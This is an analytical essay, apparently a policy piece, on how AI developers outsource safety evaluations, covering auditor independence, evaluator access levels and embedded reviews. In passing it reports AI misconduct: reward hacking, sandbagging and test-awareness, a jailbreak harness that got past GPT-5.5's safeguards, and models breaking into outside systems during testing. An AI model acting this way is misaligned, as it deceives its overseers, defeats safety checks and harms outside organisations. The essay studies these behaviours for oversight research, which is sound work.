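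The budget also affects the results. OpenAI cites a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even that result was only a lower limit on what the model could do. If the evaluator and developer haven't discussed the budget beforehand, they will probably argue about it afterwards, with the evaluator saying that a real attacker would use more tokens and the developer saying that nobody would use that many.

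Template agreements would save some of the time that developers and evaluators now spend negotiating terms case by case. Standard wording could cover confidentiality, data security and the handling of dangerous results, leaving more time to negotiate whatever is unusual about a particular model. This applies Zenger's argument that the more the parties write down, the less they have to take on trust. OpenAI's list of what a report should describe could serve as a template for the technical terms. It covers the claim, the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, the methods for drawing out the result and the checks on its validity, but not who pays or who may publish. Whoever writes a template gets their preferred terms into every agreement that uses it, so it would be better if developers didn't write it alone.

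Agreeing in advance how to settle disputes is probably also worthwhile. Lumineau and Malhotra (2011), in *Shadow of the contract*, studied 102 business disputes through more than 150,000 pages of documents. They found that how detailed a contract was affected how the companies tried to resolve a dispute, and that some approaches cost more than others. In an evaluation, the most likely dispute is over whether a result is valid. The parties could decide beforehand who will review the result and what happens if they still disagree. For instance, they could agree that the report will include both views.

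An ordinary client wants information from its contractor to see how the work is going, but an evaluator needs information from the developer before it can do the work at all. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning traces, which record a model's intermediate reasoning. Apollo used them to test whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model answered virtually every question correctly, but in 52% of the runs with this incentive, the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. None of the runs without the incentive showed such signs. Without the traces, Apollo would have had only the scores, which look reassuring on their own.

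Finally, the developer needs enough skill in-house to act on what the evaluator finds. In tests of GPT-5.5, the UK institute found a single method of attack that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. Such a finding is of little use unless someone at the developer can reproduce it, work out why the safeguards failed, repair them and check that the repair works against variations of the attack. People who can do this are the equivalent of the technical "fixers" whom Feeny and Willcocks advise companies to keep. Developers presumably have them now, and would be wise to keep them if they hand over more of the testing.

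### When the developer helps with the test

Technical help from the developer is harder to judge. OpenAI gives evaluators specific advice on "maximum elicitation", drawing out the strongest performance a model can credibly produce within a given budget. It also asks capability evaluators to use Codex, its own coding agent, as "a common floor", so that they run at least one baseline through an interface real users are likely to rely on.

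There is a good case for this help. Outsiders may have only a short time with a model that its developer has studied for months, and a poor setup makes the model look weaker than it is. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used "compaction", a way of keeping the relevant parts of a long interaction available to the model. An evaluator who didn't know this would have underestimated the danger. If OpenAI had wanted evaluators to find nothing, it could have let them use a bad harness. Evaluators are also free to improve on the floor. The UK institute used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5. The harness made the attack more effective by storing a successful trick for getting past the safeguards and applying it repeatedly.

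There is also a good case against following the developer's advice, because an evaluator who does so will tend to test what the developer has already thought of. If every evaluator gets the same advice, they may all miss the same things. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that outside testing adds robustness because assessors choose their own methods. The more the developer shapes those methods, the less the results count as a second opinion. OpenAI also advises evaluators not to overstate a weakness by giving the attacker an unrealistically large budget. This is reasonable methodological advice, but a developer could also use it to dispute almost any unwelcome finding.

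METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows how much a result can depend on a judgement about method. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would take to do the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, exploiting a loophole in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. When METR removed those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

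OpenAI rightly presents this as an example of good practice. Someone who saw only the first figure would have thought the model could do tasks about twice as long as it really could. But the correction also made the model look less capable, which a developer may prefer when a high score would require stronger safeguards. Nothing suggests that OpenAI influenced METR's decision. Still, a developer with a say in which successes count as cheating could halve the estimate without changing any of the tests. Readers would also want to see both figures because a model that cheats on long tasks may itself be a safety problem.

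Which reading is right depends partly on the result. If an evaluator follows the developer's advice and the model then does something dangerous, it hardly matters who suggested the method, because the test has shown that the model can do it. If the model does nothing dangerous, the source of the method matters a lot, because a different method might have led it to do so. Developer guidance is therefore a good way to strengthen a test, but a clean result that relies on it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

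The evaluator could therefore take a fairly simple precaution by running the test with both the developer's recommended setup and one of its own, and reporting both results. OpenAI goes some way towards this by recommending that reports on capabilities describe the elicitation guidance, the harness and the budget, which would at least let readers ask what the guidance left out.

The case for guidance is also stronger for tests of what a model can do than for tests of what it tends to do. A better harness nearly always makes a test of whether a model can hack a server more informative. But in testing whether a model tends to deceive people, there is no obvious maximum to aim for, and a developer's choice of setup could push the result either way. OpenAI leaves evaluations of such tendencies out of its recommendations, noting that more research is needed on how harness choices affect them.

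### Who remains responsible

One informed buyer described the job to Feeny and Willcocks as if speaking to a senior manager who wanted something done: "If anything goes wrong, it's my butt that gets kicked by you." The contractor may have caused the problem, but the buyer had chosen the contractor and drawn up the contract.

The same applies to a developer that buys in safety testing. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments complement a developer's internal safety processes but do not replace them. In the process it describes, the developer's own teams assess what the model can do, apply safeguards, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can contribute evidence at each stage. But they cannot retrain the model, add a safeguard or postpone the release, so it would be odd to hold them responsible for those decisions.

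Evaluators also see only part of what the developer sees. They test a particular version of a model with particular safeguards for a limited time. The developer may change the model or the safeguards the week after, and only the developer can notice that the old result no longer applies. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about outsiders who review a developer's written case that a model is safe. The documents describe how the safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice, and the review applies only to the time when it took place.

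Moving responsibility to the evaluator would also give both sides bad incentives. The developer would want the easiest test available, since commissioning a test would free it from blame. If the evaluator were held responsible for every later accident, it would either refuse the work or qualify its report so heavily that nobody could use it.

The principle also suits developers, because an industry body that says outsiders cannot replace internal processes is also saying that its members should keep the final decision. But a developer can be fully responsible for the safety of a model it releases without controlling the evaluation or having any say in its conclusions.

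## Why an evaluator is not an ordinary supplier

A good supplier learns what its client likes and provides more of it, hopes to win the next contract, and keeps quiet about anything embarrassing it learns about the client. Most clients would call this good service. An evaluator with the same habits would be captured, meaning it would serve the interests of the party it evaluates instead of those who rely on its findings.

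An evaluator can be captured without being dishonest. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) warns that a developer's own auditors may show "anticipatory obedience", or go easy on a project because they don't want colleagues to think they are slowing it down. Apollo, itself an outside auditor, meant this as an argument for outside auditors. But an outside evaluator embedded with the developer's staff for months may come to feel the same way.

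Evaluators who stay outside face other pressures. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists non-disclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for work as things that may compromise the auditors technology companies hire. Going unpaid does not fully solve the problem. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a developer that invites an evaluator without paying still controls the terms, which may include limits on reporting. They also worry about ideological capture, since an evaluator can be entirely free of the developer and still have an agenda.

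The hope of repeat business can weaken independence even when each contract looks fair. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo's theory of how this happens. An auditor spends much of its first year learning how the client works, so later audits cost it less. Rival firms know this and bid below cost to get the job, expecting to earn the money back later. The winning auditor then loses money if the client leaves early, so the client can pressure it by threatening to leave. The auditor stays honest because it risks losing its other clients if they find out that it hid something. DeAngelo therefore expected large audit firms to be more independent than small ones.

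An auditor with fewer clients has a stronger incentive to hide a client's problems. Suppose an auditor has n equally valuable clients, and loses one if it reports a problem honestly but all of them if it is caught hiding it. Hiding the problem then loses less business on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 1/n. That threshold is 1% for a firm with 100 clients and 33% for a firm with three. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a specialist evaluator is bound to be more like the firm with three.

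Simunic and Stein found DeAngelo's account rather mechanical, and noted that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall in this way. The account is more plausible for an embedded evaluator, who has to learn a developer's internal systems before testing them. Evaluators that take no money from developers still risk losing access. A commenter on Buck's notes compared their position to having a sibling who tells you everything only as long as you never tell your parents. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning. But an organisation with plenty of other work can risk annoying a developer, and Buck replied that Redwood mostly avoids the tension because losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" and not a threat to its existence.

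Capture is also a problem for clan control, because an evaluator that comes to share the developer's values, including its views on when to launch a model, is no longer much use as a check. But evaluators could instead share values with each other, holding one another to common standards of good testing as Ouchi's laboratory scientists do through their professional societies. This would not give the developer any influence over their conclusions.

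### Two kinds of audit

Accountants have long dealt with a similar problem, and divide the work into two jobs. Internal auditors check a company's controls and procedures on behalf of its board and managers. External auditors give shareholders, lenders and other outsiders an opinion on whether the company's financial statements are right.

A company can outsource internal audit much as it outsources payroll. Quarles & Brady's *Regulators Issue Joint Policy Statement on Internal Audit Outsourcing*, a law firm's summary of the rules for American banks, explains that a bank's board and management must keep ownership of the internal audit function and actively oversee the contractor. This is ordinary outsourcing advice, consistent with Feeny and Willcocks.

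In an external audit the company still pays the auditor, but its managers have no right to steer the auditor's opinion. An official of the SEC, the American securities regulator, quoted the Supreme Court's view that an auditor's public role demands "total independence from the client at all times". According to *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, the courts hold that auditors must act in the interests of the outsiders who use the accounts. The American accountants' institute admits that auditors come under pressure but contends that they can be independent enough for readers to trust them, though the article's title suggests that some disagree.

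Section 201 of the U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, passed after a series of corporate scandals, bars a firm that audits a public company's accounts from also providing it with "internal audit outsourcing services". The auditor also may not keep the company's books, design its financial information systems or act as its management.

*Independence of the External Auditor Providing Internal Audit Services*, guidance for American bank examiners, explains that a firm acting as both internal and external auditor for a client would be auditing its own work. This is because an external auditor has to decide how far it can rely on the client's internal controls, and internal audit is one of them. Suppose the firm's internal auditors failed to notice that one employee could both approve and make payments. Its external auditors would have a reason to trust their colleagues and check less. If they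 found the problem anyway, they would have to disclose publicly that their own firm had missed it.

The SEC looks for four situations when it decides whether an accountant is independent (Munter, 2022): auditing one's own work, having a mutual or conflicting interest with the client, acting as the client's management or employee, and acting as its advocate.

In AI evaluation, supplementation is like internal audit, and the developer can direct the work as closely as it likes. Confirmation is more like external audit, so an organisation that helps to design a developer's safeguards should not also assure the public that they work. This separation may be hard to arrange while so few organisations have the skills. METR, for instance, has tested Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it and has reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. If a later report relied on fixes that METR had recommended,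 METR would partly be judging its own advice.

The SEC's principles also help with embedded evaluators, who may have the same access to a developer's systems as its employees. That access alone does not make them employees, but taking instructions from the developer's managers would bring them much closer to being employees.

The examiners' guidance makes an exception to this ban for some smaller banks that are not public companies, which may use one firm for both internal and external audit in certain circumstances. By the same reasoning, it matters little if a developer uses one contractor for everything, as long as nobody outside the company relies on the results.

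### Finding a flaw and reporting it

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, in the market's estimation, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. As a formula:

q = d × r

Here d is the chance that the evaluator discovers an existing flaw, and r is the chance that it reports a flaw it has found. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions of audit quality. The other, from DeFond and Zhang, is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which is broader but does not separate finding a problem from disclosing it.

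Access mainly affects d, because evaluators who can see more tend to find more. Independence mainly affects r. The table below compares three imaginary evaluators. It assumes that everyone initially sees a 20% chance of a serious flaw, that evaluators never report a flaw that isn't there, and that they always tell the developer privately what they find.

| Evaluator | d | r | q | Chance of a flaw after a clean report, for outsiders | Chance of a flaw if the evaluator has told the developer of none |
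|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with little access | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 15% | 15% |
| Deep access, but little independence | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 15% | 5% |
| Deep access and independence | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 7% | 5% |

The figures for outsiders come from Bayes' rule:

chance of a flaw after a clean report = 0.2(1 − q) / [0.2(1 − q) + 0.8]

The numerator is the chance that there is a flaw and the evaluator either misses it or does not report it. The denominator adds the 80% chance that there was no flaw. Simunic and Stein use the same rule for an auditor that always reports what it finds, so only the chance of discovery matters. The developer's figures use this version, with d in place of q.

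These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured d or r for a real AI evaluator. But deep access can help outsiders less than expected. If d rises from 0.3 to 0.8 while r falls from 0.9 to 0.4, outsiders are only slightly better off. The extra access helps them only if r stays above about 0.34.

The developer gains much more from the same change. An evaluator with deep access and little independence reduces the developer's own doubt to 5%, and the developer would learn nothing more if that evaluator were made independent. An ordinary client would be satisfied with that, because in most outsourcing nobody else needs to know the result.

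The assumption that evaluators raise no false alarms is generous. Simunic and Stein justify it by supposing that an auditor who sees signs of an error keeps checking until sure. An evaluator with three weeks may be unable to do this. Suppose the best evaluator in the table also raised a false alarm about one in ten sound models. A clean report would still leave about a 7% chance of a flaw, but a report of a flaw would be right only 64% of the time. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to check a report's facts before it is published.

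The values of d and r are also connected. A confidentiality agreement may raise d by giving the evaluator access to internal documents, but lower r by restricting what it can say about them. An evaluator that expects the developer to suppress its findings may not look very hard, so a low r can lower d. More access can also raise r, since an evaluator with the logs can prove its case and will be less nervous about making it. Independence can raise d if the evaluator uses it to try methods that the developer hadn't thought of.

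Both parts can fail in the same audit. Anderljung and colleagues blame the failure of Enron's auditors partly on their lack of independence from management and their incentives not to criticise it, both of which are problems with r. They also blame formulaic standards and an oversight committee short of expertise and resources, which probably hurt d. Humphrey, Moizer and Turley (2006), in *Independence and Competence?*, thought that regulators had lately paid more attention to auditors' independence than to their competence, as in earlier crises. The AI developers' promises in September 2026 put less emphasis on independence and mainly offered evaluators "employee-like" access.

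### Four decisions for the developer to give up

ASPIRE, the framework that Anderljung and colleagues propose for outside scrutiny, stands for access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. The four decisions over which they want developers to give up some control come under independence, and they give a reason for each:

- Selection and pay. A developer that chooses evaluators and decides what they earn can put pressure on them and reward friendly treatment.
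- Scope and methods. A developer that controls these can declare important questions off-limits.
- Access. Evaluators can do little without it, so whoever grants it has an effective veto over the evaluation.
- Use of the results. If the developer can stop an evaluator from informing the people who need to know, they cannot act on what it found.

Selection, pay and the use of results mostly affect r, while scope, methods and access mostly affect d. Because r and d are multiplied, a developer can make an evaluation nearly worthless through one of these decisions, even if it is generous with the others. For example, if it rules a subject out of scope, d is close to zero for any flaw in that area, however honest the evaluator is.

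Evaluators can respond to poor access by giving developers bad marks for secrecy, but this can make their ratings less credible. As Buck explains, if an assessor just makes its best guess, a developer with unusually bad practices is better off hiding them. If the assessor instead assumes the worst, readers can no longer take its rating literally, and the developer can say that the assessor has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

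Anderljung and colleagues ask developers to give up only some control, and a developer still needs to know who is in its building. The control it gives up doesn't have to go to the evaluator. *Outsider Oversight* describes advantages of having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or of paying auditors from a central fund. An evaluator that made all four decisions alone might exaggerate its findings to get attention, and Anderljung and colleagues want somebody to hold evaluators to account too.

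### Five predictions

Research on outsourcing shows how clients behave when they lose control of work, and DeAngelo's formula shows why a developer might mind losing control of an evaluation in particular. Together they suggest five predictions about what developers will do. These predictions are inferences, and none of the research was designed to test them.

1. Developers will keep more evaluation in-house than they give to outsiders. Employees take orders and keep results confidential, which is valuable when the results are hard to judge and may be embarrassing. The count of system cards in which developers ran 68% of the evaluations already fits this, but so would plain convenience. Better evidence would be developers keeping back the tests that could hurt them most, even where outsiders know more about the subject.

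2. When developers lose control of an evaluator's methods, they will control inputs such as staff, premises and scope instead. Charnock and colleagues, who want more embedded assessments, themselves suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated operations and limiting what information they take off-site. The purpose is to protect trade secrets, so the presence of such rules in a contract doesn't show that a developer wants to influence the findings. Rules that protect no secret would be more suspicious.

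3. Developers will move their remaining control to publication. Steering an evaluator's daily work takes many decisions by people who understand it, whereas holding back a report takes only one. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information and leave editorial control with the evaluator. The prediction is that developers will ask for more than this, especially where access is deepest. Kalkar and colleagues already see tension over publication in the arrangements that developers announced in September 2026.

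4. Developers will give more access to evaluators they trust. Rustagi, King and Kirsch found that trusting clients use less formal control. But a developer may trust an evaluator because it keeps secrets safe or because it has never caused any trouble, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access. Access and independence will then pull apart, with the least independent evaluators seeing the most, unless someone other than the developer handles selection and pay.

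5. Developers will favour work whose main audience is internal, such as private red teaming and advice on test design. This gives them the full benefit of d without the risks of r. It will be hard to check, because unpublished work leaves few traces.

A developer's control over access can leave it with less independent evaluators, even if no evaluator changes its behaviour. A developer might start with ten strict evaluators that report 90% of the flaws they find and ten lenient ones that report 40%. If each finds one flaw and the developer stops working with those that report it, one strict evaluator and six lenient ones remain on average. Real developers are unlikely to drop every evaluator that reports a flaw, partly because journalists would notice, but a mild preference for quiet evaluators would have the same effect more slowly.

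### Developers also want to find flaws

Developers often want to hear bad news, though these predictions seem to assume otherwise. If nobody finds a flaw before release, the developer may later face accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. Charnock and colleagues say that one of the main benefits of embedded assessment is the chance to fix vulnerabilities before they cause incidents. Brundage and colleagues add that a rigorous audit can win the trust of cautious customers, help a developer in court and give it an advantage when governments choose suppliers.

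Economists have a similar explanation for why companies want auditors. Simunic and Stein explain that a bank will charge a higher interest rate or refuse a loan if a company's accounts are unaudited. Because the bank's suspicion affects honest managers too, they have good reason to hire an auditor the bank believes. The Dallas Fed likewise argues that auditors naturally have a role once a company has outside owners.

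Some evidence suggests that clients value good auditors. In a thesis chapter written with Angela Pettinicchio, Erinc found that companies prefer audit firms that do better in inspections by the American audit regulator. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) reports that audit committee members highly value accurate opinions. It also argues that audit opinions are very accurate, even though the regulator's chair had called a 46% rate of deficiencies in inspections "unacceptably high".

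But this evidence comes from a system that already limits the client's choices. Under section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit committee of board members independent of the company appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The committee members who value accuracy are therefore separate from the managers whose accounts are audited. AI developers might behave just as well under similar rules, but the evidence cannot show how they would behave without such rules.

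The bank can also protect itself by charging more, but the people a dangerous model might harm usually have no contract with its developer. Simunic and Stein accept that some managers may rationally want an audit with almost no credibility. In their model, demand for a credible audit rises when outsiders think an error is more likely or would lose more from it. This fits the timing of Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises in September 2026, which followed serious incidents and what Kalkar and colleagues call mounting public and political pressure.

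How much this weakens the predictions depends on whether a developer wants to learn about flaws itself or wants other people to know about them. A developer that wants to find flaws will use outside evaluators when they have skills it lacks, so it should do less of its evaluation in-house in specialised areas such as biology. It can still do most of the work with its own staff, so the prediction about in-house evaluation holds in a weaker form.

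Control over inputs should also be looser when it comes to scope. A developer that wants the truth has little reason to rule a subject out, because doing so keeps the developer ignorant too. It will probably keep restrictions on staff and premises, which limit what it learns much less.

A developer's willingness to let a finding be published depends a lot on whether it has fixed the flaw. It may be glad to publish a fixed flaw, because the fix makes its safety process look effective. It has more reason to withhold a flaw that is still open a week before launch. If developers do use their control over publication, they probably use it mostly on findings of this second kind.

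The prediction about trusted evaluators is the most vulnerable, but only if outsiders can tell which evaluators are lenient. A clean report from an evaluator known to be lenient convinces nobody, so a developer with a sound model would want a strict one. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which evaluators are strict while the contracts stay confidential. A developer that wants the truth may also look for evaluators who are very capable and very discreet, which still produces a high d and a low r.

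If anything, the preference for internal work is stronger. A developer that sincerely wants to find and fix flaws can get nearly everything it needs from a private evaluation, without showing anyone else the result.

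## Access: what the evaluator is allowed to examine

Developers and evaluators often argue about access as if it were one thing that a developer could give more or less of. It has at least five parts, and a developer can be generous with one and stingy with another:

- Model access covers what the evaluator can do with the model, from sending it prompts to inspecting its internal calculations.
- Information includes what went into the training data, how the developer sets up the model for users, what its own tests found and which safeguards it uses.
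- Access to staff means interviews, demonstrations, meetings and sometimes the company's messaging channels.
- Computing power limits how many tests the evaluator can run and how much of the output it can analyse.
- Time limits the value of everything else, since documents are little use to someone with no time to read them.

All five mainly affect d in the formula q = d × r, the chance that an evaluator finds a flaw that is there.

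*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which Jacob Charnock and four co-authors published in January 2026, divides model access into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers behind the output, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and often lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the evaluator chooses). With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the whole calculation, including the activations (the values passing between the layers of the network) and the gradients (how the result would change if the model's internal numbers changed). A developer can give even white-box access without handing over a copy of the model, by letting the evaluator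 work through an interface on the developer's servers.

A developer can make black-box access more useful by supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or by switching off the filters that screen prompts and answers. The public version may refuse to discuss pathogens even though the underlying model could give detailed information about them, and an evaluator who has only the public version may never discover this.

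The information a developer shares can also vary in detail. The developer may only assure the evaluator that its internal tests agree with the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR, and the evaluator then has no way to check this. It may also describe its methods and sample sizes, or provide the full reports and transcripts.

### Three levels of access

The January paper combines model access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before. The last two rows of the table are partly inferred from the methods each level allows.

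| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Black-box, with the model's reasoning, a helpful-only version and filters that can be switched off | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, sampling settings and the filters' responses | Activations, gradients and full access to the filters |
| **Information** | Topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Detailed test methods, settings used when the model runs | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
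| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Questions it can help answer** | Does the model have obvious dangerous abilities? Do the safeguards stop fairly ordinary attacks? | What could the model do after someone fine-tuned it? Would the safeguards stop a well-informed attacker? | Is the model hiding an ability? Are the developer's own test results sound? |
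| **Questions it leaves open** | Does the model have abilities that ordinary prompting fails to bring out? | Does the model behave well only because it recognises the test? | Do the developer's monitors and procedures work in daily use? |

*Expanding External Access* suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 for the largest jumps in capability or when the release decision depends on the results. It describes AL2 as clearly feasible for developers. OpenAI had already let outsiders fine-tune models and see output probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards, with details of how they worked and their known weaknesses. But no outside evaluator seems to have tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model by then, so the case for AL3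 relies mostly on experiments with models that anyone can download.

The levels are a useful shorthand, but their definitions need clarifying. The January paper describes AL1 evaluators as having too little time to rerun tests or design their own, yet its table gives them the same 20-day minimum as AL2. It also places the model's raw reasoning in AL1, whereas *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) places it in AL2. A developer that promises "AL1 access" would therefore have to explain which version it means.

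The access an evaluator needs depends on the threat being tested. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argued in 2024 that an evaluator should get somewhat deeper access than the model's users will have. If the evaluator cannot get the model to do something dangerous, users with less access probably can't either. An evaluator who wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen copy needs much deeper access, because the thief could retrain the model.

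### Missed dangers and false alarms

Limited access makes it easy to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs on average. An evaluator who gets only 500 runs has about a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰). After 3,000 runs, the chance is still about 5%. A widely used model could behave this way many times a day.

Deeper access can make each query more informative. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, an evaluator who asks it 100 times will typically misestimate that chance by about four percentage points. An evaluator who can see the output probabilities needs to ask only once. This helps less with long agent tasks, where success doesn't depend on any single output probability.

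More sampling does not help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could look harmless during an evaluation and act differently afterwards. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that if a model underperforms on purpose, the developer could underestimate what it can do and release it with too few safeguards, too little monitoring and too few restrictions on who can use it.

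A model's written reasoning sometimes shows signs of deception, as it did in Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5, but this evidence may become less reliable. Charnock and colleagues write in the later paper on embedded assessments that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling the reasoning it does write. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, which would let them look for signs of deception in the model's internal calculations instead of relying on what it writes.

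Limited access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. An evaluator may not have time to rerun a test after a surprising success. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, for example, was too high until people reviewed the successful runs and found the cheating. An evaluator who tests a helpful-only model without knowing about the public version's filters may also overstate the danger from ordinary users. Developers who want fair results therefore have their own reasons to give evaluators more time and information.

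### A week or less

Outside evaluators had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released them in 2025. For Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (about four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations. As of January 2026, *Expanding External Access* found no developer that had given outsiders longer than that.

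The UK institute's own procedure takes several weeks if it includes full red teaming, so one week is not enough. With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly have to rely on tests they already have. They can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't build a harness for the new model, adapt a test that doesn't suit it, or rerun one that failed.

Longer evaluation windows have disadvantages. The developer has to assign staff to the evaluation for longer and may have to postpone the release. It may also keep changing the model, so the version evaluators receive four weeks before launch may differ from the one the public gets. Freezing the model would prevent this, but the developer would lose four weeks of improvements. Otherwise, someone has to work out which results still apply to the released version.

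Some of this pressure comes from treating evaluation as the last step before a launch. An evaluator who already knows the developer's systems and has worked with earlier versions of the model could do much more in the final week. Such arrangements began to appear late in 2026, when Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI.

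### How much each resource helps

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits to test whether a developer that won't let evaluators look inside its model could make up for this by giving them more queries or more computing power. They trained a neural network, which they call a probe, to play the auditor. They varied how many layers of the target model the probe could see, how much data it got from queries, and how large it was, which was their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

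In the fairness task, the probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers that sort cases into two categories. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for reasonably large probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, because the gap between the groups is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

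The second task was to detect cheating by the developer: the probe had to tell whether the developer had passed on the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored this on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 1,500 small classifiers, probes given only the final answer scored about 0.50, however much data they had. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised the result by 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes made little difference. An evaluator who tests a frontier model through the developer's interface has a similar problem, because they have to trust that the answers come from the model they are supposed to be testing.

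The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer, the one nearest the output, raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could partly replace access. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers scored 0.90, while probes with 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98.

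These results give developers and evaluators room to compromise. For some tasks a developer can keep its model closed and offer more queries, and for others it may be able to reveal one layer and keep the rest secret. *Expanding External Access* accepts that deeper access can partly make up for limited time, but doubts that one part of access can generally replace another, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find without looking inside the model. The cheating task supports this view, since no amount of data made up for seeing only the final answer.

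But none of the three tasks is a dangerous-capability evaluation. The classifiers had only five inputs each, and a larger probe is not much like a larger budget for an agent that spends days trying to hack a server. The lie detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Probes with the most data and full access scored 0.99 on average on lies like those in their training and 0.67 on other lies, and for some kinds of lies deeper access made the results worse. The probes were trained on models instructed to deceive, whereas safety evaluators mostly worry about models that deceive without being asked.

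Goyal and colleagues also found that the value of access varied between models. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to spot from the text alone. A standard that sets the level of access based on tests of one model might therefore set the wrong level for another.

### What a finished model cannot show

Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally, long before its public release. Second, many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Third, a model that recognises when it is being tested may behave well in every test.

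The AI agents a developer uses internally may have fewer guardrails than the public version, and may be able to reach the company's production code, its safety tests or even the files that contain the models. A misaligned agent could sabotage its work or interfere with the training of its successor. This damage may happen before an outsider tests the finished model.

OpenAI's break-in to the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 happened in this way, during internal testing. Apollo thinks no test of a final version could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which models undergoing hacking tests got into other organisations' systems, and that one of Meta's models did something similar.

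Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence about whether its model would subvert the people in charge of it:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert them.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried it while the company was using it internally.
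4. If the model reasoned about subverting them, someone would detect it.

Tests of a finished model mostly provide evidence about the second claim. To check the others, an evaluator would need to see the training tasks and how the developer scored them, the records of what the model did inside the company, and the monitors that were supposed to catch misbehavior.

A developer could give remote evaluators a copy of its internal systems. But the evaluators would have trouble confirming that the copy was accurate, and the developer would have to keep updating it as the real systems changed. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer to put evaluators inside the company.

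### Two early embedded reviews

METR carried out the first embedded review in March 2026, when one employee spent three weeks examining Anthropic's agent monitoring. METR described one of the weaknesses it found as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with access only to the finished model would have been very unlikely to find this weakness, because it was not in the model.

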